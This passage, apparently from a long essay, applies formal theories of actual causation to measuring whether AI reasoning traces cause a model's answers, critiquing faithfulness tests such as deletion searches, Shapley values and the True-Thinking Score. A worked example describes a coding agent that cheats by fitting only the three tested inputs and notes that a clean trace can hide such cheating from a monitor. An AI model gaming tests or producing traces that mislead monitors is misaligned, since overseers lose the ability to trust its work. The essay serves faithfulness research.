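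Steps in a reasoning trace differ in how much they can be varied. A step that says only "So the condition holds" leaves little to vary, even if the model relied on it. A tester could replace an idle phrase such as "Let me think" with "The answer is C", and the model might well answer C, but the original phrase did not have that influence. Alternatives should therefore keep the step's role, replacing one result with another or one premise with another. Testers should also be wary of ranking different kinds of step by how much influence they have.

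### Purpose and normality

Some philosophers think that which alternatives count depends on what is normal. Suppose someone's flowers die while the owner is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. One explanation is that a cause has to depart from what is normal or expected. Lewis thought instead that both failures were causes, but that the Queen's is not worth mentioning.

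Menzies makes causation relative to a model of the situation and its default state. Blanchard and Schaffer object that defaults are unnecessary, because a good model already leaves out possibilities that nobody takes seriously, such as the Queen watering the flowers. McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, worries more broadly that if causal facts depend on our models or interests, then whether a gun's firing caused a death is no longer an objective matter. Contrastivists have a good reply. Our interests may decide which alternative we ask about, but they don't affect the answer once we have specified that alternative. For example, Suzy would have been ill if she had bought the cake, regardless of what anyone wanted to know.

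Replacing a reasoning step with a row of dots might change the outcome, but it is an unrealistic alternative because most models would not write dots in the middle of a calculation. A tester can get more realistic alternatives by having the model generate the step again many times. This works only if the new versions differ in content, and on easy steps they may all give the same result.

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) compares choosing a causal model to arguing in court. A lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the other side must know what counts as a fair attack on it. *Contrastive causation in the law* (Schaffer, 2010) suggests that explicit contrasts could help lawyers phrase causal questions. To find out whether speeding caused a crash, for example, a court should compare it with driving at a lawful speed,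 because comparing it with staying at home would make almost any driving a cause.

People who read traces also have different purposes. Suppose a coding agent writes that the tests check only three inputs, and then produces a program that works on those three and nothing else. Three people might ask whether that line caused the agent to cheat:

| Who is asking | The line rather than... | Cheating rather than... | What it means if the agent still cheats |
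|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor who looks for cheating in traces | No written reasoning | Writing a proper program | A clean trace is no guarantee of an honest program |
| A debugger who wants to fix the agent | "The tests check random inputs" | Writing a proper program | Correcting this line is not enough |
| A reader who expected the agent to admit failure | "I can't solve this, so I should say so" | Admitting failure | The line does not explain why the agent failed to do so |

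The agent might cheat without any written reasoning but write a proper program if the line says that the inputs are random. The monitor would then get a null result, while the debugger would find an effect. The monitor would have learned something important, that the agent can cheat even when its trace is clean, but not whether the agent used the line when it was there.

### What a contrast cannot repair

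Naming the contrast makes a causal claim precise, but it doesn't remove redundancy. In the multiplication trace, the check still yields the right product if a researcher deletes the first calculation, rewords it or replaces it with dots. Whichever contrast the researcher chooses, changing only the first calculation doesn't change the answer, and neither does changing only the check.

If an edit replaces one of two sufficient steps with a wrong number, the model might switch to that number. The edit also adds a rival result, so the switch shows how the model settles a conflict that did not exist in the original trace. Comparing a trace that contains both calculations with one that contains neither does restore dependence, but it supports only the claim that the model used the pair.

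Comparing the trace with more than one alternative is more useful when the trace preempts an unwritten route. Suppose the model calculates the answer directly only when the text contains no result. Deleting the reasoning then triggers the direct calculation, and the answer stays the same. Inserting a wrong number doesn't trigger it, so the answer changes to follow that number. This pattern is good evidence that the model was reading its original answer from the text.

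This fails if the model corrects every planted error it finds, because every grade of edit will then give a null result, however many alternatives the tester tries. Lewis discusses a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and will take control if he is about to do anything she doesn't want. Jones does what she wants on his own, so she never acts. Any change to his initial brain state would have led to the same behaviour, so that state has no direct influence on what he does, and Lewis has to rely on a chain of influence through later events. In *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, Jovanović (2025) points out that two prominent counterexamples to the influence theory, one by Schaffer and one by Hall, have a very similar structure.

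### A defence of simple dependence

Northcott argues in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* that causation is just counterfactual dependence, understood contrastively. If he is right, neither a preempting event nor a reasoning step that had a backup is a cause.

He argues that science and medicine look for causes by asking what would make a difference, and that people's intuitions about preemption are less consistent than philosophers assume. He gave each of several stories to about 40 people and asked how far they agreed that the preempting event was a cause, from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement. In one story, a meteorite breaks a window just before a second one would have. People mostly agreed that the first meteorite was a cause, with an average of 2.24. In another, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and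 the receptionist gives it to a new guest, though she had plenty of others. People mostly disagreed that returning the coupon enabled the new guest to get a free drink, with an average of 5.59. They also disagreed, less strongly, that bad weather caused the victory of a footballer who was about to win anyway (4.62).

Northcott's explanation is that we usually call something a cause if it is the kind of event that normally produces the effect. We notice that the event made no difference only when the story makes the outcome look inevitable. The meteorite judgement would then be an illusion. He admits that his evidence is preliminary and that the survey results fit the opposite view equally well, where the judgements about the other stories are the illusion. He prefers his own view because it keeps the theory of causation simple and close to scientific practice.

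*A question of detail* (2021) reports that people's choices of cause match counterfactuals about the specific event as it actually happened. Without the first meteorite, for example, the window would not have broken in quite that way, so the ordinary judgement that this meteorite broke it is consistent with counterfactual dependence. This approach is less useful for reasoning traces, because option D is the same letter however the model arrives at it, though a tester who records the model's full response has more detail to compare.

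On Northcott's view, a null result from a good edit shows that the step was not a cause. This holds even if the model read the step and copied its answer from it, provided the model could have worked out the answer anyway. The view is enough for someone who only wants to know whether changing the step would change the answer, but anyone who wants to know where the answer came from would still have to find out whether the model copied it from the step or worked it out another way.

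## Holding the backup fixed with formal definitions of actual cause

When a researcher removes a cause that has a backup, the backup can produce the effect instead. Many modern definitions of causation therefore keep the backup idle, as it actually was, while removing the cause. If the effect then disappears, the removed event counts as an actual cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea by treating A as a cause of B if, given some appropriate condition C, B would not have happened but for A. The definitions differ mainly in which conditions count as appropriate.

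### Active routes

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's can reach it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock would still hit and shatter the bottle if he didn't throw.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Hitchcock made this procedure exact. A route from *X* to *Z* is a series of variables where each appears in the equation for the next. To test a route, we hold every variable on any other route from *X* to *Z* at its actual value and change *X*. If *Z* changes, the route is active, and *X* is a cause of *Z*.

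Take the structure in which the trace preempts an unwritten route, where *R* = *L* and not *T*, and *A* = *T* or *R*. The trace is present and the model could also answer directly, so *T* = 1, *L* = 1, *R* = 0 and *A* = 1. The trace affects the answer directly and also by keeping the unwritten route idle. To test the direct effect, we hold *R* at 0 and set *T* to 0:

*A* = 0 or 0 = 0

The answer is lost, so the trace caused the answer. The unwritten route can affect the answer only through *R*. Setting *L* to 0 leaves *R* at 0 and *A* at 1, so the unwritten route was not a cause.

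If both routes act, then *A* = *T* or *L*, and there is no *R* to hold fixed. Setting only *T* or only *L* to 0 leaves *A* at 1, so neither has an active route to the answer. Hitchcock added weakly active routes for cases like this. To find one, we can set variables outside the route to values they did not actually have, as long as everything on the route keeps its actual value. With *L* held at 0, the answer depends on *T*, so the trace is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the unwritten route.

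The proviso prevents idle backups from counting as actual causes. In the preemption structure, setting *T* to 0 would make the answer depend on *L*, but it would also change *R*, which is on the unwritten route, from 0 to 1.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, points out that testing one route at a time can miss an obvious cause. Suppose the first step of a trace reads a figure off a chart, and two later calculations each use that figure to reach the answer. Without the first step, the trace would not reach the answer. But if we hold either calculation fixed while testing the route through the other, the trace still reaches the answer, so neither route is active. Weakly active routes fix this case, though Halpern notes that they have other problems.

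### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions have the same outline:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. With certain other variables held fixed, changing the cause removes the effect.
3. The cause has no superfluous parts. If dropping a cigarette started a fire, the cause is not dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

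The versions differ only in condition 2. In the 2005 version, we may hold other variables at values they never had. As a safeguard, restoring the cause must also bring back the effect, even if some of the other variables return to their actual values. In the 2015 version, we may hold variables only at their actual values, so the safeguard is unnecessary.

In the example behind the 2005 revision, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, loading the gun was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Similarly, a model can start on one method in a reasoning trace, abandon it and solve the problem by another. Under the 2005 and 2015 versions, the abandoned start did not cause the answer.

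The two later versions differ on symmetric cases. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. Under the 2005 version, each is a cause, while under the 2015 version only the two together are a cause and each is "part of a cause". Lewis allowed both verdicts. In the trace that works out 4,817 × 263 twice, the calculation and the check are therefore two causes under the 2005 version and two parts of one cause under the 2015 version.

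Halpern sees an advantage in the 2015 verdict. If the wood were so wet that the fire needed both the lightning and the match, each would be a cause in its own right, so the 2015 version, unlike the 2005 version, distinguishes the two situations. He also says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

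Condition 2 can require a long search. A trace with 30 steps has more than a billion possible sets of steps to hold fixed, and testing each set would require another run of the model. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a tester would need some idea of where the backup is.

### Quasi-dependence and necessary elements

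Lewis's quasi-dependence gives similar verdicts by a different comparison. Hitchcock and Halpern consider an odd version of the actual case, in which the backup fails to act even though nothing prevents it. Lewis applies the ordinary counterfactual test to a different case, one with no backup but exactly the same process from cause to effect.

The case of the major and the sergeant shows why a matching process is not enough for causation. The soldiers hear the sergeant just as they would have if the major had been silent, so their advance quasi-depends on the sergeant's order, although they were obeying the major. Similarly, if a model reads every figure in its trace but always answers with the last one, a quasi-dependence test could wrongly count the earlier figures as causes of the answer.

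The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a legal test for causation from earlier work by Hart and Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that all held, that were together enough for the effect, and that would not have been enough without the cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had proposed something similar in 1965. The test handles symmetric cases easily. The first calculation is a cause because it is enough for the product by itself, while an empty set of steps is not, and the check is a cause for the same reason.

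Mackie tried to define what makes an element necessary by asking whether a formal deduction of the effect has to mention it. A later paper, also titled *Causation*, objects that what causes what shouldn't depend on the language used to describe it. It proposes looking instead for a lawful situation in which the same sufficient condition holds and the effect does depend on the element. For the first calculation, that situation could be a trace without the check.

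Preemption is harder for the legal test. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a case where Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set for her death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright replies that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that this condition adds nothing to the sufficiency of the set, because either the poison kills her or she is already dead.

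An idle unwritten route is in the same position as the poison. If *L* = 1, the model will give its answer whether or not there is a trace, so *L* = 1 is sufficient and the backup counts as a cause. Wright's reply suggests fixing this by counting a route only if it ran to completion, but then the tester has to know whether it did. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) rebuilds the legal test with structural equations and gives conditions under which it matches the Halpern–Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

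### The verdicts on written and unwritten routes

This table applies each definition to the three structures from the section on unwritten routes, with both routes available (*T* = 1 and *L* = 1). Each entry lists the causes of the answer.

| Definition | The trace preempts | The unwritten route preempts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Active route | Trace | Unwritten route | Neither |
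| Weakly active route | Trace | Unwritten route | Each |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Trace | Unwritten route | Each |
| Halpern, 2015 | Trace | Unwritten route | The two together |
| Quasi-dependence | Trace | Unwritten route | Each |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set, without Wright's repair | Each | Each | Each |

The 2015 verdicts take only a few lines to check:

- **The trace preempts.** The working is the same as for the active route: with *R* held at 0 the answer depends on the trace, and nothing we can hold fixed makes it depend on the unwritten route.
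- **The unwritten route preempts.** Here *Q* = *T* and not *L*, and *A* = *L* or *Q*. Hold *Q* at 0 and set *L* to 0. Then *A* = 0, so the unwritten route is a cause. Setting *T* to 0 never changes *A*, so the trace is not.
- **Both act.** Neither change alone removes the answer, but setting both *T* and *L* to 0 gives *A* = 0, so the two together are a cause.

Five of the seven definitions agree about both kinds of preemption, so a tester's choice among those five matters only when both routes act. The model's structure matters much more, and the tester has to determine it by means other than the definitions.

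### Sharing out responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no verdicts. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. If an event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the effect depended on it. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

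If a trace has two sufficient steps, removing one makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the answer appears in four steps that are each sufficient, each has a degree of 1/4. Basu and Chakraborty's necessity score is 0 in both cases, the same as for text that the model ignores, whereas on Chockler and Halpern's scale only the ignored text gets 0. The degrees are not shares of the credit, though, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6.

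When the trace preempts the backup, its degree of responsibility depends on which counterfactual situations we allow. If we can hold *R* at its actual value of 0, nothing else has to change and the degree is 1. But this means imagining a model that has no trace and still leaves a working backup unused. If that seems too far-fetched, we have to suppose that the backup was unavailable, which is one change, so the degree is 1/2. Halpern treats Suzy's throw in the same way.

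Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given someone's uncertainty. Suppose a tester thinks the three structures are equally likely and gives the trace a responsibility of 1 if it preempts, 0 if the unwritten route does, and 1/2 if both act. The trace's degree of blame is then 1/2. A tester who was certain that both routes acted would report the same number, so it would be better to publish the three probabilities too.

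Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, including 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> and a version that weights some variables more than others. He cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in rough agreement with the formula, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many different changes would make an event decisive.

### The backup has to appear in the equations

These definitions can't hold a backup fixed if the equations leave it out. Suppose a tester models a question with only *T* and *A*, and the language model can answer that question directly. Then *A* = 1 whatever *T* is. With no backup variable to hold fixed, the trace can't qualify as a cause.

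Adding *L* is not enough either, because the equation becomes *A* = *T* or *L* for all three structures. Under the 2015 version, the verdict on the trace changes like this:

| Variables in the equations | The trace actually preempts | The unwritten route actually preempts |
|---|---|---|
| *T* and *A* | Not a cause (wrong) | Not a cause (right) |
| *T*, *L* and *A* | Part of a cause (wrong) | Part of a cause (wrong) |
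| *T*, *L*, *A*, and *R* or *Q* | Cause (right) | Not a cause (right) |

The answer in the top row is right by luck, because a model with only two variables would give the same answer for any trace with a backup.

Adding a variable that stands for nothing new can also change which events count as causes. In the forest fire example, lightning and a match both start the fire. Halpern adds a variable for the match starting it without lightning, so that the fire happens if there is lightning or if the match acts alone. Only the lightning is then a cause. He considers this a virtue, because someone who writes the equations that way cares only about whether lightning was responsible.

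Adding a variable like *R* can mislead a tester. Halpern's new equations have the same form as those for a preempting trace, with lightning in place of the trace. Suppose both routes acted. From the same evidence, a tester who adds the variable "the unwritten route acted alone" will find that only the trace was a cause, while one who adds "the trace acted alone" will find that only the unwritten route was. *R* is useful only if it stands for a separate event inside the language model that the tester could look for without already knowing the verdict.

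One of Hitchcock's criteria for an apt set of variables would prevent this mistake. He requires different variables to stand for events with no logical connection. "The unwritten route acted alone" logically implies that the trace did not act, so the two events cannot have separate variables. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, also warns against the reverse error of combining separate events in one variable. A "source of the answer" variable with the values "trace" and "unwritten route" would hide how one source can keep the other idle.

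Halpern and Hitchcock also require stability, meaning that adding further variables should not overturn the verdict. The two-variable model above fails this requirement. Hitchcock also requires that the variables capture the essential structure of the situation, but that is little help to a tester who is trying to discover the structure. He describes choosing an appropriate model as "more a matter of art than science".

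Adding the wrong variables to a model can also create causes. In an example of Hall's, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If each track has its own variable, we can hold "the train is not on the left track" fixed and put the switch back. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive, so the switch counts as a cause. In a reasoning trace, "I'll use algebra instead of trying values" could be a switch of this kind, if both methods lead to the same answer.

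### A check that found nothing to correct

Sometimes people judge two situations differently even though the same equations describe both. In a case known as bogus prevention, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and never adds the poison. The victim survives, and most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. Let *N* be 1 if there is no poison and *B* be 1 if there is an antidote. The victim survives if *N* or *B* is 1, and here both are. The same equation describes a bottle shattered by two rocks that hit it together.

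The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause, while the 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern finds the 2015 result reasonable but accepts that intuitions may differ, and suggests that considering normality can rule out even this partial role. Blanchard and Schaffer argue instead that some cases seem to match only because their equations leave out too much.

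The check in a reasoning trace is like the second rock if the model takes the product from both the calculation and the check. If the model uses the check only to catch slips and the calculation contained none, the check is like the antidote, because there was nothing for it to correct. Deleting either line gives the same result in both cases.

A further variable separates them. Let *N* be 1 if the calculation has no slip, *C* be 1 if the check is there, and *K* be 1 if the check corrects a slip:

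*K* = *C* and not *N*
*A* = *N* or *K*

Here *A* = 1 means the model gives the right product. In the actual run *N* = 1, *C* = 1 and *K* = 0, and the equations have the same form as those for a preempting trace. The sound calculation is the cause, and the check is an idle backup. Unlike an unwritten route, a correction may appear in the trace, so a tester may be able to tell whether *K* is 0 by reading it.

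### Half a dose of poison

In the cases so far, each route was either enough for the answer or not. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) considers partial contributions. In its example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. Each could have given him a different amount. Jane is a cause of his death under the 2005 version, but not under the 2015 version or the legal test, because Julie's dose was enough by itself and stopping Julie would have saved him.

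The 2015 verdict changes if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Bob would then still have died if just one of the women had changed her dose, and would have lived only if both had. Jane therefore becomes part of a cause, even though everyone's actual actions are the same. She also becomes part of a cause if we replace Julie with two people who give 99% of a dose each, although her share of the poison is now smaller.

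The 2005 version can be just as sensitive to what might have happened. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. B is a cause only if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg.

Dyrkolbotn argues that we lack evidence for excluding Jane as a cause. We can exclude Billy's throw because his rock never hit the bottle, but we can't point to anything that stopped Jane's poison from working. He proposes that a candidate cause should count as a cause until something independent shows that another event blocked it, and says he knows of no widely endorsed definition in the Halpern–Pearl tradition that meets this standard.

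This would reverse the burden of proof in tests of reasoning traces. If a step could have helped produce the answer, the tester could not dismiss it just because the answer stayed the same, and would have to show what kept it from contributing. That seems right when nothing is known about how the model combined its sources. A step should still be ruled out as a cause if no setting of the variables makes the answer depend on it, as with text that the model ignores.

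Language models probably resemble the Jane and Julie case more often than the Suzy and Billy case, because several sources can each raise an answer's score a little. If the unwritten route supplies more than enough support and the trace supplies half of what the answer needs, whether the 2015 definition counts the trace as a cause depends on how weak we allow the unwritten route to have been. A tester who uses that definition should state the range of strengths allowed for the unwritten route.

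### Whether anyone can write the equations

In one sense, the equations for a language model already exist, because the model is a program that computes each of its internal numbers from earlier ones. A researcher with access to the model can overwrite any of those numbers.

Random sampling is not a serious obstacle. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls a domain causally deterministic if some complete and realistic set of variables leaves chance only in the background conditions. For a sampled answer, the background conditions can include the random draws that pick each word. Reusing the same draws after an edit makes the two runs easier to compare, at least until the new text differs in length and the draws no longer line up.

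The hard part is mapping billions of internal numbers to *T*, *L* and *R*. A tester controls *T* directly and can estimate *L* by forcing the model to answer without a reasoning trace. But *R* records whether the unwritten route produced the answer on a particular run, and the text doesn't show that.

Holding *R* at 0 is harder still. We have to suppose that the trace is gone and that the model could answer directly but doesn't. No edit to the trace will produce that combination, because removing the text triggers the backup. Dyrkolbotn raises a similar objection to the rock-throwing example. In the usual equations Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the equations rule out a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit. With a language model the situation is at least possible in principle, if a researcher can disable the unwritten route inside the model without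 damaging how the model reads the trace.

There may also be no *R* to find. The model may add up support from both routes, which the converging pathways that Dutta and colleagues found would allow. Neither route would then depend on the other, and an equation with a threshold, like the one for the poison, would describe the model better than any of the three structures.

### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, uses structural causal models to audit AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps. The equations are

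*s<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*q*, earlier steps; *θ*) + *ε<sub>i</sub>*
*a* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*q*, all steps; *θ*)

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is a step, *a* is the answer, *q* is the question, *θ* is the model's parameters and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random noise. An AI editor rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original. The agent then writes the later steps again and gives a new answer, *a*\*. The faithfulness score is

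*φ* = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *S* is the similarity of the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If the edit was strong enough and the answers are still very similar, Khanzadeh records a violation.

The experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, and reversed the logic of the agent's first step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were.

| Type of question | Average faithfulness | Violations |
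|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

It is unclear how many traces these figures cover. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 audited traces. The table must cover more than those 30, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more.

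Despite the formal notation, this is a test of simple dependence. An unwritten route could run from *q* to *a* inside *f<sub>a</sub>*, but no variable records whether it acted, so the test can't hold it fixed. The test doesn't hold the later steps fixed either. Khanzadeh defines faithfulness as causal consistency, meaning that a change in the reasoning must change the answer. The definition therefore assumes a premise that fails when there is a backup.

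In one audit, the editor made the agent start from a denial that humans cause climate change, but its final answer barely changed (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the agent bypassed its own logic and used the trace as a justification after the fact. But he also reports that agents often notice the contradiction in a later step and return to their original view. If an agent corrects itself in the trace, getting the same answer is poor evidence that the trace is only a justification after the fact.

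He also argues that the answer has nearly the same probability with the original step and the altered one, and that this proves the step "non-essential" for factual questions. If the probabilities are as he describes, the agent could do without that step. He also infers that the agent's stored knowledge produced the original answer, but his result is compatible with all three structures in the table of verdicts. The low violation rate in mathematics may mean only that the agent had fewer backups there.

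The framework could be extended with a variable *K* that is 1 if the later text rejects the planted claim and 0 otherwise. The original run had no planted claim, so *K* was 0. Following the 2015 definition, a tester would hold *K* at 0 by preventing the agent from correcting the claim, then check whether the answer changed. Keeping only the runs in which the agent happened not to correct the claim would be easier but less reliable, because those runs may differ in other ways. Holding *K* at 0 would prevent written repairs, but the agent could still make unwritten ones.

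*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also borrows from Pearl, using his probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. It measures a step's necessity by whether the correct answer requires that step, so if two steps were each enough for the answer, neither would count as necessary. As future work, Khanzadeh lists changing several steps at once and testing particular causal paths. Either could detect some of the causes that his current test misses.

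## Editing steps in groups and in altered contexts

When two written steps are each enough to produce the answer, a tester has to change both to see the answer change. Several methods do this, or approximate it, using only edited text and the model's own outputs. They are much better at detecting a backup step that is written down than one that is not.

### Deleting steps together

A trace with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps and 1,048,576 subsets (2<sup>20</sup>). At one second per run, testing every pair would take about three minutes and testing every subset about 12 days. Testing only pairs may not be enough, because if a trace states a result three times, deleting any two copies leaves the third.

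Deleting one step at a time tends to reveal less as traces get longer. Zhai and colleagues found that in three of their four models, a smaller share of steps was individually necessary on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, although MATH-500 is harder. They attribute this to MATH-500's longer traces, in which each step contributes less.

A tester can shorten the search by reading the trace and deleting all the sentences that state the same result. A reader may overlook some backups, though, and a greedy search doesn't rely on spotting them:

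1. Check that the model gives its original answer with the full trace.
2. Delete one step. If the answer survives, leave the step out. Otherwise put it back.
3. Repeat for each remaining step, always starting from the shortened trace.

This takes 20 rounds for 20 steps. Nikankin and colleagues sampled five answers per round and required at least four to be correct. They used only problems for which the model needed its trace, and searched only the opening part of the trace that was enough to produce the answer. When they ranked steps by a measure of influence computed from the model's internals, 18–31% of that part remained. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33%, and following a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, left 31–43%. Random order left less than Gemini's ranking on all ten combinations of model and problem set, so an AI judge's opinion is a poor guide to which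 steps a model can do without.

These figures show that most of the text can be deleted at once without losing the answer, which single deletions can't establish. If deleting more text never brings back a lost answer, the remaining steps are also causes under the legal test of a necessary element in a sufficient set. Which of two equivalent steps remains depends on the order of deletion, so it helps to run the search in several random orders. A step that remains in some orders but not in others probably has a backup elsewhere in the text.

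*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a search that takes less compute and works backwards from the answer. It masks each sentence in turn, picks the one whose removal most lowers the model's probability of the answer, and then looks for the sentence that matters most to that one, continuing until it reaches the source material. Redundancy can misdirect the first step, because if two sentences each fully support the answer, masking either one makes little difference, and the search may pick a less important third sentence.

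### Shapley values

An early proposal for dividing credit among redundant steps came from Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine blanking out every step and then restoring them one at a time. A step's Shapley value is

the average, over all possible orders, of *P*(answer after restoring the step) − *P*(answer just before)

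Gao's example is a model that takes the most common of three numbers in its trace. Changing one number leaves a majority intact, so single edits have almost no effect. Under Shapley's method, restoring the second number completes a majority, while restoring the first or third has no effect. Each number comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/3.

When two removed steps are put back one at a time, the answer returns with the first if either step is enough, and with the second if both are necessary. Averaged over both orders, each step gets 1/2 in either case, so the values show that the steps contributed but not whether one was enough or both were necessary.

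Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of steps, so Gao scored only the numbers in a trace. On one example sentence, the credit for GPT-4 was spread about as widely as an even split among 3.1 numbers, compared with 2.2 for the much weaker text-davinci-001. We would expect this pattern if redundancy grows with capability, but one sentence is very little evidence.

One commenter objected that the Shapley method adds steps in any order, whereas order matters to a language model. The steps keep their original places in the text, but many of the orders require the model to read a late step without the earlier ones it builds on.

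Unwritten routes are a bigger problem. The Shapley values of all the steps add up to the effect of having the whole trace rather than none of it. If the model gives the same answer without the trace, that total is 0, even if the trace preempted the unwritten route.

### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* avoids the search through subsets by testing each step in only two contexts. In a post about the paper, Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain that a step and the text before it may both be necessary ("and"), or either may be enough ("or"), as when a step verifies a result the model already has. One context is not enough because tests that change only one step can mislabel an "or" step as unfaithful.

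The procedure for one step is:

1. Record the model's answer after the full trace.
2. Cut the trace immediately after the step. The context is everything before the step.
3. Write an altered step by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, or delete the step if it has none. Alter the numbers in the context in the same way.
4. For each of the four combinations of context and step, add "The final result is" and record the probability of the original answer.

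Two differences follow from these four probabilities:

necessity effect = *P*(intact context, original step) − *P*(intact context, altered step)

sufficiency effect = *P*(altered context, original step) − *P*(altered context, altered step)

The score is the average of their absolute values:

score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

The absolute values are there because a model can use a step that makes its final answer less likely, for example when the step is wrong.

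Sufficiency raises a step's score here but lowers it on Basu and Chakraborty's measure. If a model can answer from the question alone, it does as well with the altered step as with the original, so the subtraction gives an effect of 0.

The next table gives the score in ideal cases, where each probability is 0 or 1. The four middle columns give the probability of the original answer.

| What the answer requires | Both intact | Only step altered | Only context altered | Both altered | Score |
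|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either the step or the context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Both the step and the context | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5 |
| The step alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 |
| The context alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| Neither, because an unwritten route secures the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |

In the top row, altering a verification step has no effect while the earlier calculation is intact, but the answer depends on the step once the calculation is wrong. The score detects this dependence however many earlier copies of the result there are, because the method alters the whole context together. Like Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, the method sets the rest of the trace to values it did not actually have.

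In the bottom row, an unwritten route still produces the answer after every edit, so the score is 0 whether the model ignored its trace or read its answer from it. No other formula based on the same four probabilities could distinguish these cases, because different ways of combining the routes can produce the same probabilities. The exception is a model that calculates without writing only when the text contains no result, since it will follow altered numbers.

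If the original answer is still likely in the "both altered" column, a low score is little evidence about whether the model used the step, so testers should publish that probability next to the score. They should also publish the two effects separately, because a score of 0.5 can come from either an "and" step or an "or" step.

Testing a figure in only two contexts can also miss a contribution it shares with others. Suppose a model answers with the majority value among three figures, and a tester scores the last one. In the intact context, the first two figures agree, so changing the last one doesn't change the answer. The same is true in the altered context if the first two are both changed to the same wrong value. The last figure's measured effect is then 0 in both contexts, although Gao's method would give it a third of the credit. Altering only one of the first two figures would reveal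 the last one's influence.

### Low scores and pruning

The current version of *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reports scores for eight recent models on the MATH problems and counts a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By this measure, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. For the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, the paper gives "over 30%" in one place and about 35% in another. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations.

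On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, steps written by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.03 on average, but 2.3% scored above 0.7. Scores for self-checks also varied. Zhao and colleagues found that around 12% of that model's self-checks, and 21% of those written by a small Nemotron model, scored below 0.005.

Some of the low scores may come from problems the model can solve without a reasoning trace, so these percentages do not measure how many steps went unused.

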